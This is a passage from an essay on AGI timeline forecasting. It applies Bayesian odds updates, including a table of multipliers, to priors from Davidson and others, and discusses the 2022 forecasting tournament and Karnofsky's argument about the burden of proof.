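The tournament's participants gave these claims very different probabilities in 2022. In a survey afterwards, according to Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, but only a 3.8 percent chance that the world economy would by then have grown more than 15 percent in a single year. Experts gave 25 and 16 percent. The superforecasters' answers were not very consistent, though. About 26 percent gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, while about 38 percent agreed that it would arise within fifty years, which is nearly the same claim. Since a small change in wording affected their answers that much, the second digit of their probabilities can't mean much.

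### Updating by odds

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Suppose AI's progress since 2020 is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Davidson's central estimate of 8 percent, or odds of 8 to 92, then becomes odds of 80 to 92, or about 47 percent. A sceptic who starts from the 1 in 41,000 that Haldane's rule gave after 200 failed prophecies ends up at about 1 in 4,100. The factor of ten is illustrative, so the table shows others too. Its middle column starts from Laplace's answer for the same 200 failures.

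| How much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true | From 8% | From 1 in 202 | From 1 in 41,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 21% | 1.5% | 1 in 13,700 |
| 10 times | 47% | 4.7% | 1 in 4,100 |
| 100 times | 90% | 33% | 1 in 411 |
| 1,000 times | 99% | 83% | 1 in 42 |

The 8 percent dates from the end of 2020. The updated priors for the end of 2026 are 2.6 percent counting years and about 5 percent counting researchers. Multiplying the odds by ten raises these to 21 and 35 percent. This calculation is fairer for someone deciding today, and it leaves AGI by 2036 possible but less likely than not.

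The 2022 tournament offers a rough guide to how large the factor should be, because the experts expected advanced AI around 2046 and the superforecasters expected it around 2060. The experts' average probability for the four AI results was 2.5 times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios for the four results to get a factor of about 65 in favour of the experts' view. But all four had the same cause, so the right factor is probably much nearer 2.5. The AI Digest survey suggests an even smaller one, since people who expected AGI early and people who expected it late predicted the next year about equally well.

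The later results should count for more, because hardly anyone who expected AGI late also expected AI to prove famous conjectures in 2026. But nobody recorded how likely they thought those proofs would be if AGI were still fifty years away. Some people who expect a long wait would now say that AI was always going to succeed at mathematics first. That is easy to say in hindsight, and judging by the AI researchers' median date of 2054, few were saying it in 2024.

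The factor also differs from one claim to another. Suppose AGI by 2036 has a prior of 8 percent and an explosion by then has a 25 percent chance if AGI arrives, so the explosion has a prior of 2 percent. If the evidence raises the probability of AGI to 47 percent but has no bearing on what happens afterwards, the probability of an explosion rises to 0.25 × 47 percent, or about 12 percent. All of that large increase comes from AGI becoming more likely, because the 25 percent hasn't changed. A follower of Thorstad who had put that conditional chance at 2 percent would now put the overall probability of an explosion at about 1 percent.

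### The burden of proof

Even a long exchange of arguments may not settle which prior to start from. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, with rewards for sharing the best arguments, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views because nobody could embarrass them with the results for decades.

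Each side in such disputes tends to put the burden of proof on the other, and *Forecasting Transformative AI: What's the Burden of Proof?* (Karnofsky, 2021) discusses who should bear it. Karnofsky was writing about AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, a more careful description of what taw called a new world. He considered the objection that any given century is unlikely to be the most important of history's many, so people who pick their own need extraordinary evidence. He replied that we have many reasons to think this century is unusual before we look at AI in any detail.

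One of those reasons is the history of growth. The objection is strongest if all centuries start out equal, but they don't, because the economy and the number of researchers have grown so much. Under the weights Davidson used to test early starting dates, a hundred modern years count for about half to three-quarters as much as all the years from 5000 BC to 1956 combined. Karnofsky also took Davidson's prior itself to show that, because AI research has a short history and fast-growing investment, we shouldn't be too surprised if it succeeds soon.

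Karnofsky's answer seems right about AGI, and it gives both sides something to prove. Someone who accepts the 8 percent prior but is 95 percent sure of AGI by 2036 needs evidence that is about 220 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't, and nothing in the forecasting record is nearly that strong. Someone who defends a probability of 1 in 41,000 has to show that AI will fail for the same reason the prophets did. Karnofsky's answer is less complete for an intelligence explosion, because a short history of AGI research doesn't show what AGI would do.

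Karnofsky's probabilities require weaker evidence than critics might suppose. According to one of the 2022 tournament's teams, quoted by Hadshar, he gave more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and 67 percent by 2100. Davidson's prior gave 8, 13 and 20 percent for the same years. Moving from 13 to 50 percent takes evidence about seven times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and moving from 20 to 67 percent takes a factor of about eight. Karnofsky thought he had evidence that strong in 2021, before any of the tournament's forecasts had failed. The same factor of seven would raise the sceptic's probability from 1 in 41,000 to about 1 in 6,000.
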